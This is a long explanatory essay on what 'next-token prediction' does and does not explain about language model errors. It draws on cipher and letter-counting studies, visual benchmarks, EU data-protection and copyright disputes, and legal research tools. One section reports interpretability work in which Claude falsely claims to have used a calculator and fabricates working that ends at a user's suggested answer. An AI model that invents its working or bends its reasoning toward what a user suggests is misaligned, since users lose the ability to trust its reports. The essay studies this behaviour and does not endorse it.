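In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it some of the same tasks. Its accuracy on ciphers rose from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. So o1 did nearly as well on the least likely messages as GPT-4 had on likely ones, but a message's probability still made a large difference.

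The penalty for rare tasks mostly disappeared. When o1 formed acronyms, it was right 100% of the time using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second. The penalty returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used more reasoning tokens for unlikely answers, and far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its accuracy on the two was almost identical.

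McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons the effect persists when models reason. The reasoning is generated text, so each step may favour likely wording. And if the model weighs several lines of reasoning, it may favour one that ends in a plausible sentence. The Decoder's *language models use a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning* describes another 2024 study, in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 wrote out their steps while decoding ciphers. Accuracy depended on how likely the answer was, what the models had learned in pretraining, and the number of steps. Only the first two factors have much to do with the slogan, since anyone who takes more steps has more chances to make a mistake.

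*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) measured accuracy on the first, second and third letters of each answer. GPT-4o's accuracy held steady only for ordinary English words in a Caesar cipher with a shift of 3. That suggests that GPT-4o had memorised how common words look in this well-known cipher and was less reliable when it had to apply the rule. The paper also treats the decline in accuracy from the first letter to the third as a sign that models favour likely tokens. This is weaker evidence, because a model that loses its place would show the same decline.

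All these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't establish how strong the effect is in the reasoning models of 2026. Models can also easily avoid the effect by writing and running code, because a program that shifts letters is equally accurate on any sentence. In informal trials, GPT-4 did much better on such tasks when it could do this.

### How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK?

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked several chatbots how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", telling them to reply with only the number if they knew it. The correct answer is one. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, and their answers included "6" and "7".

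A language model receives tokens, not letters. If the tokenizer split "DEEPSEEK" into "DEEP" and "SEEK", the model would receive two ID numbers, which don't show the letters. It would have to rely on what it learned in training about how each piece is spelled. A person has a similar problem when asked how many Es there are in "17", because the digits don't show the letters of "seventeen". In *SyntaxBench* (2026), English strings averaged 3.2 characters per token and random strings only 1.9, so a token of ordinary English typically hides more letters.

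A reasoning model can get around this by spelling the word out first. In "D-E-E-P-S-E-E-K", each letter is normally a separate token, so the model can go through the letters one by one and keep a count. Spelling the word out changes the form in which the model has the letters, but the model still produces one token at a time, and "1" was never an unlikely answer, so neither the output reading nor the cipher explanation accounts for the improvement.

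However, tokenisation is only part of the cause. McCoy and colleagues' models did well on a test of spelling out their tokens. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found larger differences between models. After seeing a few examples, LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% of its tokens perfectly, compared with 59% for Amber-6.7B. Every model named the first letter correctly more than 94% of the time, but accuracy fell for later letters.

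Tokens don't seem to be the only obstacle to counting letters. *See the Text* (2025) showed a small Qwen model pictures of the text instead of tokens, and the model's counting accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 63.8%. That removed about one error in seven, although reading pictures may introduce new errors. *CharBench* (2025) found that counting accuracy correlated strongly with how many times the letter occurs, and more weakly with how the tokenizer divided the word.

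A model that must reply with a bare number has to recall the spelling and count the letters within the computation for a single token. Zhang and colleagues' questions about prime numbers caused errors in much the same way. Kalai and colleagues' prompt forbade commentary, which kept the model from writing out its work, the step that would have helped most. The best explanation therefore combines two facts that the slogan leaves out: the model doesn't see individual letters, and it has no room to work through the count.

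Likelihood may still influence which wrong number appears. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small open models and found that many scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing. Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was, while LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly. Most letters in a word occur only once, so "1" is a sensible default for a model that can't count them, and it would have been right for DEEPSEEK. A defender of the slogan could reply that people mostly ask this question about words with repeated letters, which could explain an answer of "2" or "3" but not "7".

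### One square root and two cosines

Arithmetic shows more clearly how different processes can lead to the same token. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote about three calculations with what happened inside it.

When Claude found the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it first taking the square root of 64, which is 8, and then getting 0.8 from that. Claude's written working matched these steps.

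The model had no way to compute the cosine of 23,423 directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave a number. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for making something up without regard for the truth. They add that a model could still make an informed guess, because the cosines of random numbers tend to lie near 1 or −1. About 41% are above 0.8 or below −0.8, although those values make up only a fifth of the range. Such a guess would be close to what the slogan describes.

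In the third problem, Claude had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude worked backwards from that answer. Features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to features for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8". Claude then gave 0.8 as the cosine, though the actual value in radians is about 0.755, and multiplied it by 5 to get 4, presenting this as ordinary working.

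The researchers tested this account by suppressing features in Claude itself. Suppressing the "4 divided by 5" features made an answer beginning with 8 less likely. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved the answer away from 0.8, as expected if Claude was using the user's number.

They then changed the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Claude's working changed each time to end at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, Claude second-guessed itself but always found that the root of 64 is 8. This comparison is especially convincing because it doesn't depend on how anyone labels the features. The evidence that Claude was purely guessing in the calculator example is weaker, because it rests on finding no calculation in an incomplete graph.

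Claude arrived at 0.8 twice, once by calculating a square root and once by working backwards from a suggestion. Someone who knew only the probability of the next token could not tell which method Claude had used, even though the first is reliable and the second gives an answer that depends on what the user wrote.

The training reading explains the backward working reasonably well. In most text, a worked solution agrees with the answer people expect, so steps leading to 4 are a likely continuation. Training on human approval could also encourage this, because users like agreement. Lindsey and colleagues can't decide between these explanations, because their method doesn't trace why Claude attended to the suggestion. They chose the problems with a clear idea of what they would find, so the study shows that Claude can reason backwards like this but not how often it does.

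### Easy questions about pictures

The most recent collection of simple mistakes is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts, and kept those where a failure would look absurd. The results therefore show what kinds of mistakes remain, but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

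The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The exam groups its questions into families of four variants, and on its strictest measure a model gets credit for a family only if it answers every variant correctly across repeated attempts. The five models averaged 85.8% on that measure.

If the errors were random slips, equally likely on any question, a model with 97% accuracy that tried each of the four variants just twice would get all eight right only 78% of the time (0.97⁸). The real average is higher, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Unlucky draws during sampling can't be the main explanation, because they wouldn't keep affecting the same questions.

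Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 questions (58%), according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Models must therefore have gone wrong on questions with pictures at nearly twice the rate for text-only questions, or more. The most common visual errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

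Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. The comparison with DEEPSEEK suggests that this is because a model learns the spelling of its tokens in training and can write out their letters, but has no similar knowledge of a photograph it has never seen. If the image encoder, which converts images into numbers, loses the exact position of a mug, later reasoning cannot recover it. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) similarly attributes errors in reading graphs and instruments to image encoders, which it describes as "pattern recognizers rather than measurement instruments".

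Other recent tests also trace many failures to perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferences about things the image doesn't directly show, and 5% to abstract reasoning. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. In an early round of *HumanSightBench* (2026), every model failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions.

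Such widespread failures suggest a common cause, but the models share both next-token prediction and broadly similar ways of handling images. To decide between the two, we need to know whether the errors tend towards likely answers.

### Which errors follow the likelier answer

McCoy and colleagues' method, which keeps the task the same and changes how likely the right answer is, can be used on any of these errors. If accuracy falls as the right answer becomes less likely, probability is part of the explanation. The table applies this test to the evidence so far.

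| Error | Does the likelihood of the output predict it? | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word in a decoded message | Yes, strongly | How common the cipher is, number of steps |
| Wrong count of words | Yes, round numbers are easier | Length of the list |
| Wrong count of letters | Partly, as some small models default to "1" | Letters hidden inside tokens, no room to spell |
| Cosine without a suggested answer | Possibly, if the guess follows common values | No means of calculating it |
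| Cosine with a suggested answer | Only if we include the user's suggestion | Working backwards |
| Misread picture | Sometimes | Detail lost when the system converts the image |

*Science Edge Evaluation* separates two kinds of visual failure in scientific questions. In the typical model, 33.4% of failures came from reading the image too imprecisely, for example when taking a value from a curve. Another 21.5% came from prior knowledge that overrode the image, as when a model described a familiar scientific mechanism although the figure showed something else. The second kind is the visual counterpart of writing "changed" for "chanted", and the training reading of the slogan predicts it well.

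*Humanity's First Exam* also has text questions of this type. In 52 of them, a model must hold back its natural output to follow an instruction, and in 32 it must manipulate symbols while ignoring what they mean. A likely continuation can easily lead a model to a wrong answer on either kind.

A model that misreads the colours of the neon sign has probably failed to see them. The right answer is "green; yellow; white; blue; blue", and no familiar order of colours would lead a model to answer differently. By contrast, a model that called a blue banana yellow would be following what people usually write about bananas.

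## Official rules that rest on the token explanation

Regulators and judges sometimes have to decide what a language model contains, and several have started from how it handles tokens. In the clearest example, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data, because they hold only fragments of words and the statistical relations between them. The argument matters because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people rights to see, correct and delete data about themselves.

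### From tokens to "no personal data"

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Discussion Paper* (2024) separates the language model from the chatbot around it, which also has an interface, filters and perhaps a search function. The argument is about the model alone, and it has five steps:

1. A language model works only with tokens. A short German question about whether a language model is "personenbezogen" (related to a person) becomes 12 tokens, among them "person", "en" and "ogen", and each token becomes a number.
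2. Training places the tokens in relation to one another. After "Mü", for instance, the model learns to expect "ller", which completes the surname Müller, more often than "he", which makes the word for "effort".
3. The name "Mia Müller" is therefore nowhere in the model. There are only "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the relations between them reflect patterns in German, not facts about a woman of that name.
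4. If a chatbot writes "Mia Müller has lied", the model has composed a new sentence. It hasn't looked up a record.
5. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, information is personal data only if it "relates" to someone. An IP address, an exam answer or a vehicle identification number does so because it points to a particular person. Tokens and their relations don't.

The authority concludes that keeping a model on a server doesn't count as processing personal data. It also concludes that people can demand access, correction or deletion for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself, and that other companies may lawfully use a model even if its developer broke the law in training it.

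All three conclusions depend on the claim that the model contains no personal data, and the token argument is the main support for that claim. The rule here follows from word prediction, which many official documents mention only in passing. The claim could have another basis. The Hamburg paper cites the Danish authority, which had compared a model to a statistical report containing only aggregate results. That comparison works as long as the model has aggregated everything, since a statistical table with only one person in a cell still reveals something about that person.

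### What the fragments leave out

The third step doesn't follow from the first two. Suppose Mia Müller's ten-digit phone number appears many times in the training text, and each digit is a token. A model that has memorised the number might give each correct digit a probability of 0.99 when it completes "Mia Müller's phone number is". It would then write the whole number about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). A model with no information about her would give each digit a probability of about 0.1 and get the whole number right about once in ten billion attempts.

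No single digit reveals anything about her, and the prompt contains only her name, so the difference must come from the weights. By the authority's reasoning, a phone book would contain no personal data either, since its individual letters and digits mean nothing on their own.

The example of "Mü" and "ller" makes the argument look stronger than it is because it considers only two tokens at a time, like the tally in the nothing-else reading of the slogan. The authority mentions that context matters but doesn't consider the implications. In a current model, each token's probability depends on all the text before it, and a long enough context can pick out one person.

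A footnote in the paper cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, after which the chatbot talked about the bridge whatever the user asked. The authority uses the experiment to show that adjusting one part of a model risks affecting the rest. But the experiment also shows that the model represented one particular bridge, which is hard to explain if the model holds only word fragments and general patterns. Lindsey and colleagues similarly found features tied to Michael Jordan in Claude.

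Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found direct evidence of memorisation in 2021, when they recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. GPT-2 is a base model, but the Hamburg Commissioner describes such reproduction as occurring in fine-tuned models. The Commissioner's paper cites the study only for its remark that memorisation can be hard to discover.

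The authority responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that a model might match its training text by coincidence. It adds that extraction usually takes a deliberate attack, which requires expertise and may be illegal in Germany. Confirming that a passage is real also requires the original training data, which developers rarely release. When another team reported extracting data for about $200, the authority answered that this covered only the queries, not the skilled work or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

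Coincidence can't explain a long number or a full address. The argument about effort is stronger, because the law considers only means that someone is reasonably likely to use, but it assumes that there is data to extract. Some people can also check the result without the training data, since a person who sees their own phone number will recognise it.

The authority is right that a model has no separate record for each person that an engineer could delete, and that the training text as a whole can't be rebuilt from the weights. But the weights could still contain some of the text, including some people's details.

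Other lawyers and regulators soon took different positions. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called the finding controversial. The law firm VISCHER's *Part 19* (2024), published two days after the Hamburg paper, argued that the answer depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. In October 2024 the authority in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, noted that a person may be identifiable even from data coded as numbers. The authority expects providers to assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data as output, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

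### The same premise, a different conclusion

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took up the matter at Ireland's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, describes models much as Hamburg does. Models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate, only parameters that represent probabilistic relationships in the training data. But the board infers from this that someone may be able to work out personal data from those relationships. In its view, such data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

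The two authorities therefore don't disagree about how tokens work. They disagree about whether a statistical form removes the link to a person, and a description of next-token prediction can't settle that. One has to examine what a particular model reveals, which is what the board requires. A model counts as anonymous only if both of these are unlikely enough to be "insignificant":

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
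- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

The table compares the practical results.

| Question | Hamburg, July 2024 | EDPB, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a language model contain personal data? | No | It depends on the model |
| What must a developer show? | Nothing about the stored model | Evidence that extraction is very unlikely |
| Can unlawful training affect a company that later uses the model? | No | Yes, unless the model is anonymous |

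In the last case, authorities should consider whether the company appropriately checked how the developer trained the model. Hamburg's conclusion holds only where the developer has shown that the model is anonymous. If operating the model then involves no personal data, the EDPB agrees that the GDPR doesn't apply to that operation and that earlier violations shouldn't affect the model's use.

This rule is better because its outcome depends on evidence, but it is much harder to apply. The board gives no number for "insignificant", and a test that finds no personal data might only have used the wrong prompts.

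### Nine song lyrics in Munich

A German court examined the same issue under copyright law. GEMA, which manages rights for composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine German song lyrics, including those of "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and had switched off web search in the custom versions they used. The answers contained altered but recognisable versions of the lyrics.

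OpenAI's defence was close to Hamburg's argument. It said its models store no specific training data and only reflect what they learned from all of it, which lets them generate statistically likely sequences of tokens. On this account, even the probabilities don't exist in the model until a user enters a prompt. OpenAI added that nearly all the disputed answers were hallucinations because they didn't match the lyrics word for word.

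The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled largely for GEMA in November 2025. In its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court found that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this memorisation legally counted as copying. It reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for a model to produce by chance.

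OpenAI had argued that a user can provoke almost any output. To demonstrate this, it gave the chatbot 13 riddles, such as one asking for a German word meaning "without breath" and another asking for the result of six times six. Together, the answers included lines from two of the songs. But OpenAI's prompt supplied those words, whereas GEMA's questions supplied only the title, so the rest had to come from the model. GEMA had also told some of its custom chatbots that they were experts on song lyrics, but that instruction contains no lyrics either.

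Without rejecting the token explanation, the judges used OpenAI's own description against the company. They held that a model contains a copy of the lyrics if it can generate "statistically likely" token sequences that recognisably reproduce them. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which permanently discards part of a recording and is still a copy, and to a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file. These comparisons show that a copy needn't be complete or stored in one place, which also answers the Hamburg paper's argument that a model is unlike an encrypted file because no key restores all the training data.

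The dispute over the wrong words shows how decoding can obscure the cause of a model's errors. GEMA said that the models had memorised the lyrics perfectly, with probabilities often near 100%, and that the errors came from randomness OpenAI had added when choosing tokens. OpenAI denied that its technology had a separate decoding step after the model. It also told the court that ChatGPT's models don't always choose the most likely token, because that could cause problems such as endless repetition. That statement contradicts the slogan if the slogan means that a model always outputs the most likely token. Greedy decoding, which does always choose the most likely token, would be a simple test of GEMA's account. The errors should disappear if GEMA is right, and any that remained would be the fault of the model's memory.

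OpenAI also argued that it couldn't completely prevent its models from reproducing training text, because current research offers no way to make a model "unlearn" a particular item. That is hard to reconcile with its claim that the models hold no specific content, since a model that held none would have nothing to unlearn.

The ruling is limited evidence against Hamburg's position. The court notes that researchers suspect repetition is the main cause of memorisation, and popular lyrics appear on many websites. A model that has memorised them may not have memorised the address of someone mentioned on a single web page. Copyright law and the GDPR also apply different tests to what a model contains. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025) nevertheless argues that the judgment matters for data protection, since both fields need an account of how these models work.

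OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case went to the Munich Higher Regional Court. It may eventually reach the EU's Court of Justice. The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when LG München I (2026) decided a similar case against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. The case concerned six songs, and the court again ruled largely for GEMA. According to Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026), a central question was also whether the AI stores the songs. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, says that Suno admitted using "Forever Young" during development and that the judgment isn't final.

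### A wrong birth date and an invented crime

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that the chatbot did so repeatedly instead of telling users that it lacked the information. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the complaint says OpenAI told Schrems it couldn't stop ChatGPT from generating the false date. OpenAI also didn't disclose where the date had come from.

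Both sides relied on the prediction explanation. In announcing the complaint, noyb used OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT answers by predicting the words most likely to come next as proof of a violation, concluding that the company can't guarantee accurate answers. OpenAI gave the way the system generates text as a reason it couldn't correct an individual fact.

The explanation supports neither position very well. Kalai and colleagues' theorem about birthdays makes it unsurprising that a base model gets a rarely mentioned date wrong, but a finished chatbot can abstain. Without finding and editing the date in the weights, OpenAI could train the model to decline such questions or add a filter that withholds the answer. According to noyb, OpenAI offered to block answers by filtering on Schrems's name, but said that this would also block everything else about him. That difficulty is real, but it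 results from using a crude filter rather than from predicting tokens.

The Hamburg Commissioner's theory wouldn't defeat the complaint either. The Commissioner concludes that someone who enters their own name into a chatbot and gets wrong information about themselves can demand correction of the output. The EDPB says that data obtained from a model may be inaccurate "because statistically inferred", but still treats it as personal. So a false birth date falls under the GDPR even if the model produced it by statistical inference and had no true date to store.

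A second complaint, in March 2025, concerned a much more harmful fabrication. ChatGPT had told a Norwegian user that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. The group, noyb, again blamed a system that merely predicts the next most likely word. Next-word prediction explains why the output resembled a crime report, but not why the model produced one about this man and not about most other people whose names it doesn't recognise. The group was more specific about the remedy. It asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results. Fine-tuning can reduce fabrication, but no training method discussed so far has eliminated it.

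Neither case has produced a ruling. Austria's authority decided in September 2024 that it wasn't solely responsible for the first case, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaints unit in January 2025. noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in late 2025. The Irish commission also took the lead on the Norwegian complaint, which was pending as of about November 2026. Poland's regulator had already opened an investigation in 2023 after a similar complaint from the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about invented biographical details, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

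### Advice that survives a better explanation

Many official documents introduce a rule by saying that language models just predict the next token, even though the rule doesn't depend on that explanation. One way to check is to substitute a more accurate explanation and see whether the rule would change. Most practical advice about fabrications would stay the same, but Hamburg's conclusions about the GDPR would change.

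The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published NIST AI 600-1, a guide to the risks of generative AI, in July 2024. The guide uses "confabulation" for false content that a system presents with confidence. The term also covers answers that contradict the prompt or something the system wrote earlier. The guide describes confabulation as a natural result of how these models are designed, because they approximate the statistics of their training data, for instance by predicting the next word.

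The guide then concedes that such prediction can produce both accurate and inaccurate text, so its explanation, like the slogan, doesn't show why a system gets some things wrong and others right. The definition also doesn't explain why a model guesses instead of abstaining. An organisation would learn more about its system's errors from the guide's recommended measures than from the definition. These include checking the sources and citations in a system's output before and after release, and not judging a system from a few anecdotes. Lin praises the guide for distinguishing between pretrained, adapted and deployed systems and for asking developers to document fine-tuning and the use of retrieved documents.

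The October 2025 edition of the guidance for judges in England and Wales is closer to the slogan. It says that public chatbots don't take their answers from authoritative databases, and that their output is the combination of words the model predicts to be most likely, which isn't necessarily the most accurate answer. The warning about databases is useful because people often mistake a chatbot for a search engine. The rest is imprecise, since it amounts to the likeliest-token reading and many chatbots now search the web before answering.

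None of this weakens the guidance's advice that judges should check any information from an AI tool before relying on it and avoid using such tools for legal research they can't verify independently. The guidance also warns that chatbots may invent cases, citations and quotations. Courts have already sanctioned lawyers for submitting such inventions.

The advice to "check every citation" is sound because looking up a citation usually takes a few minutes, and missing a fake one can do serious harm. Those reasons have little to do with tokens, and the advice would be just as good if badly designed rewards caused every fake.

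The crude explanation works less well for choosing between remedies. A manager who thinks errors come from picking likely words might lower the temperature, which does little to correct a false answer the model already rates as most likely. The same manager might see no point in telling the model that it may admit uncertainty, though that change to the prompt made fake citations much rarer in Naboulsi's study.

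### Publishers' policies and Lin's four distinctions

Lin has made the most systematic attempt to show how folk theories, the informal explanations people use to make sense of a technology, enter official rules. Lin proposes four distinctions that such theories tend to blur:

- **Training and deployment.** A model that learned by predicting tokens may now be part of a product with search and other tools. GeneGPT, for instance, is a system that lets a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genetics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.
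- **The distribution and a sample.** One answer is a single draw from the model's probabilities under particular settings, so it doesn't show everything the model could produce.
- **Three kinds of memory.** Information can be in the weights, in the current conversation, or in a separate store such as a user profile or log.
- **Competence and agency.** A system can perform a task well without having beliefs or intentions.

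The distinction between model and product clarifies the dispute with noyb, since OpenAI can correct a product's output without correcting the model. Any rule based only on whether "the AI" stores data has a gap, because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of memory. A company could use a model that satisfies the EDPB's test and still keep every user's conversation in its logs.

Lin applies the distinctions to the AI policies of the academic publisher SAGE and two American psychology associations, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA), as they stood on 1 April 2026.

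| Policy | What it says about AI | What Lin thinks it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| APS | It can write text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible" | Search, tools and checking affect what a system produces |
| SAGE | Training that ends in a certain year can leave its knowledge incomplete | A product may look up newer information |
| SAGE | It may reproduce long passages without citing them | Uncredited paraphrase is a more common problem |
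| APA | Its operator will probably have access to what users enter | Access depends on how each product stores data |
| SAGE and APS | It can't replicate "human creative and critical thinking" | Performance varies from task to task |

These criticisms of the wording are fair, but several of the statements are true, if incomplete. A model can write something that sounds right and is scientifically wrong. Lin also accepts that the policies are right to require disclosure, citation checks and confidentiality. Those requirements pass the replacement test, since an editor who understood language models perfectly would still want authors to check their references.

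Lin's analysis shows that the policies contain folk theories, but not that any editor made a worse decision because of them. Showing that would require comparing decisions under differently worded policies. The closest evidence in Lin's article is a study of journals by He and Bu, which suggests that wording may matter little. About 70% of the journals had adopted an AI policy, and most of these policies required disclosure, but authors still rarely disclosed AI use. Journals with and without a policy didn't differ detectably in how much AI-assisted writing they published.

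Lin's distinctions could make the most practical difference to the confidentiality rules. A reviewer who pastes an unpublished manuscript into a public chatbot may be giving it to a company that keeps it and trains on it, while a reviewer who runs an open model on their own computer sends it to nobody. A policy that treats both as "entering information into AI" forbids the safe option along with the risky one, and explaining how the model predicts tokens wouldn't help an editor tell them apart.

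Lin sees a similar problem in court orders that followed the first scandals over invented cases. Some require lawyers to disclose any use of AI, whether it corrected their spelling or fabricated a precedent. Requiring lawyers to confirm that every cited case exists would address the actual harm, and would apply equally to citations made up by a person.

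## Legal research tools sold as free of fabrication

People who think chatbots invent court cases because they predict words instead of looking things up will want one that does look things up, and several companies have sold such products to lawyers. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". In February 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said the company's method cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues found no evidence for these claims and ran the first pre-registered test of such tools (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024).

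### What a database changes

These tools use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database for documents that seem relevant to the question and adds their text to the prompt, and the language model writes an answer. If a lawyer asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model on its own must recall the year from its weights, but with retrieval the year is in the prompt.

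The model still writes one token at a time, so the output reading of the slogan is as true of these tools as of any chatbot. Retrieval only changes the text the model continues. It should help most when the model lacks a fact that some document states plainly, and much less when the search finds the wrong documents or the model misreads the right ones. Both risks are common in law, because many legal questions have no single document that answers them, and a document on the right topic may come from the wrong state or from before a higher court changed the rule.

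### 202 questions for three products

Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they tested GPT-4 without a database. Of their 202 questions, 80 covered general legal research, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

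The researchers graded each answer on whether it was correct and whether its sources supported it. Suppose a tool answers that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right. It counts as a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning that doesn't support the claim. Refusals and answers with no source count as incomplete. Any false statement makes an answer a hallucination, whatever it cites.

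This is broader than fabrication, since a model that misreads a case has some basis for what it writes. It is also much broader than LexisNexis's promise, which was only that its links would lead to real documents. The researchers point out that LexisNexis could keep that promise with a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
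|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But the last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI had a low overall rate mostly because it left questions unanswered. When it and Westlaw's tool did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for mistakes.

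The comparison probably favors the legal tools slightly, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which can encourage guessing. But they deliberately chose hard questions, so 17% and 33% are not estimates of how often the tools went wrong in ordinary use.

### Errors that retrieval left

In response to a question about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided. The false answer drew on a case that the search had retrieved, probably because it matched the words "judge" and "Luther", the name of one of the parties.

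More often, the tools misread what they had found. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. It also reported that a court had recognised players' rights to the digital content they created in the game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant company. According to another answer, the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do.

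Magesh and colleagues compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved, and judged what had contributed to each hallucination. The columns add up to more than 100% because some errors had several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source didn't apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
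| Error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search might have prevented many of the errors in Lexis+ AI. It would have helped Westlaw's tool less, because that tool often retrieved relevant documents but produced wrong conclusions from them. These judgements are inferences, since the companies don't reveal which passages reach the model.

The training reading can explain some of the misreadings. A model may have trained on far more text stating a general rule than text stating an exception, and may follow that training over a document it is given. Ask Practical Law AI answered that courts test abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. The three articles it cited all discussed the change, and one had the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. But three decades of legal writing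 treat the old standard as current law, so the model may have given it as the likely continuation despite the articles the tool had retrieved.

Westlaw's software seemed to leave out citations to overruled cases while still repeating what those cases said. This apparent safeguard made errors harder to find, because the claims most likely to be out of date had no source that a lawyer could check.

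### Legal tools since 2024

These rates describe products from the spring of 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives 17% to 33% as the rate for legal tools that use retrieval, but three products tested in one season can't support such a general claim. A newer benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, has AI agents complete 120 legal tasks across 24 areas of practice. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

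Court records show that recent tools still make such errors, but they don't show how often. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noticed that a brief had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel, which Thomson Reuters acquired when it bought Casetext, was by then Westlaw's AI platform. The lawyer, Steven Howe, admitted that a staff member had uploaded court documents and used the software to write the first draft.

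The brief cited real authorities, but three of its quotations appeared in none of them. It also claimed that in an earlier case the court had reversed a defendant's longer sentence for a leadership role, when the court had upheld it. The judges removed Howe from the appeal, denied him payment for it and referred the matter for possible discipline. They warned, citing Magesh and colleagues, that the risks remain even when a trusted company provides the tool.

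### How many cases courts have found

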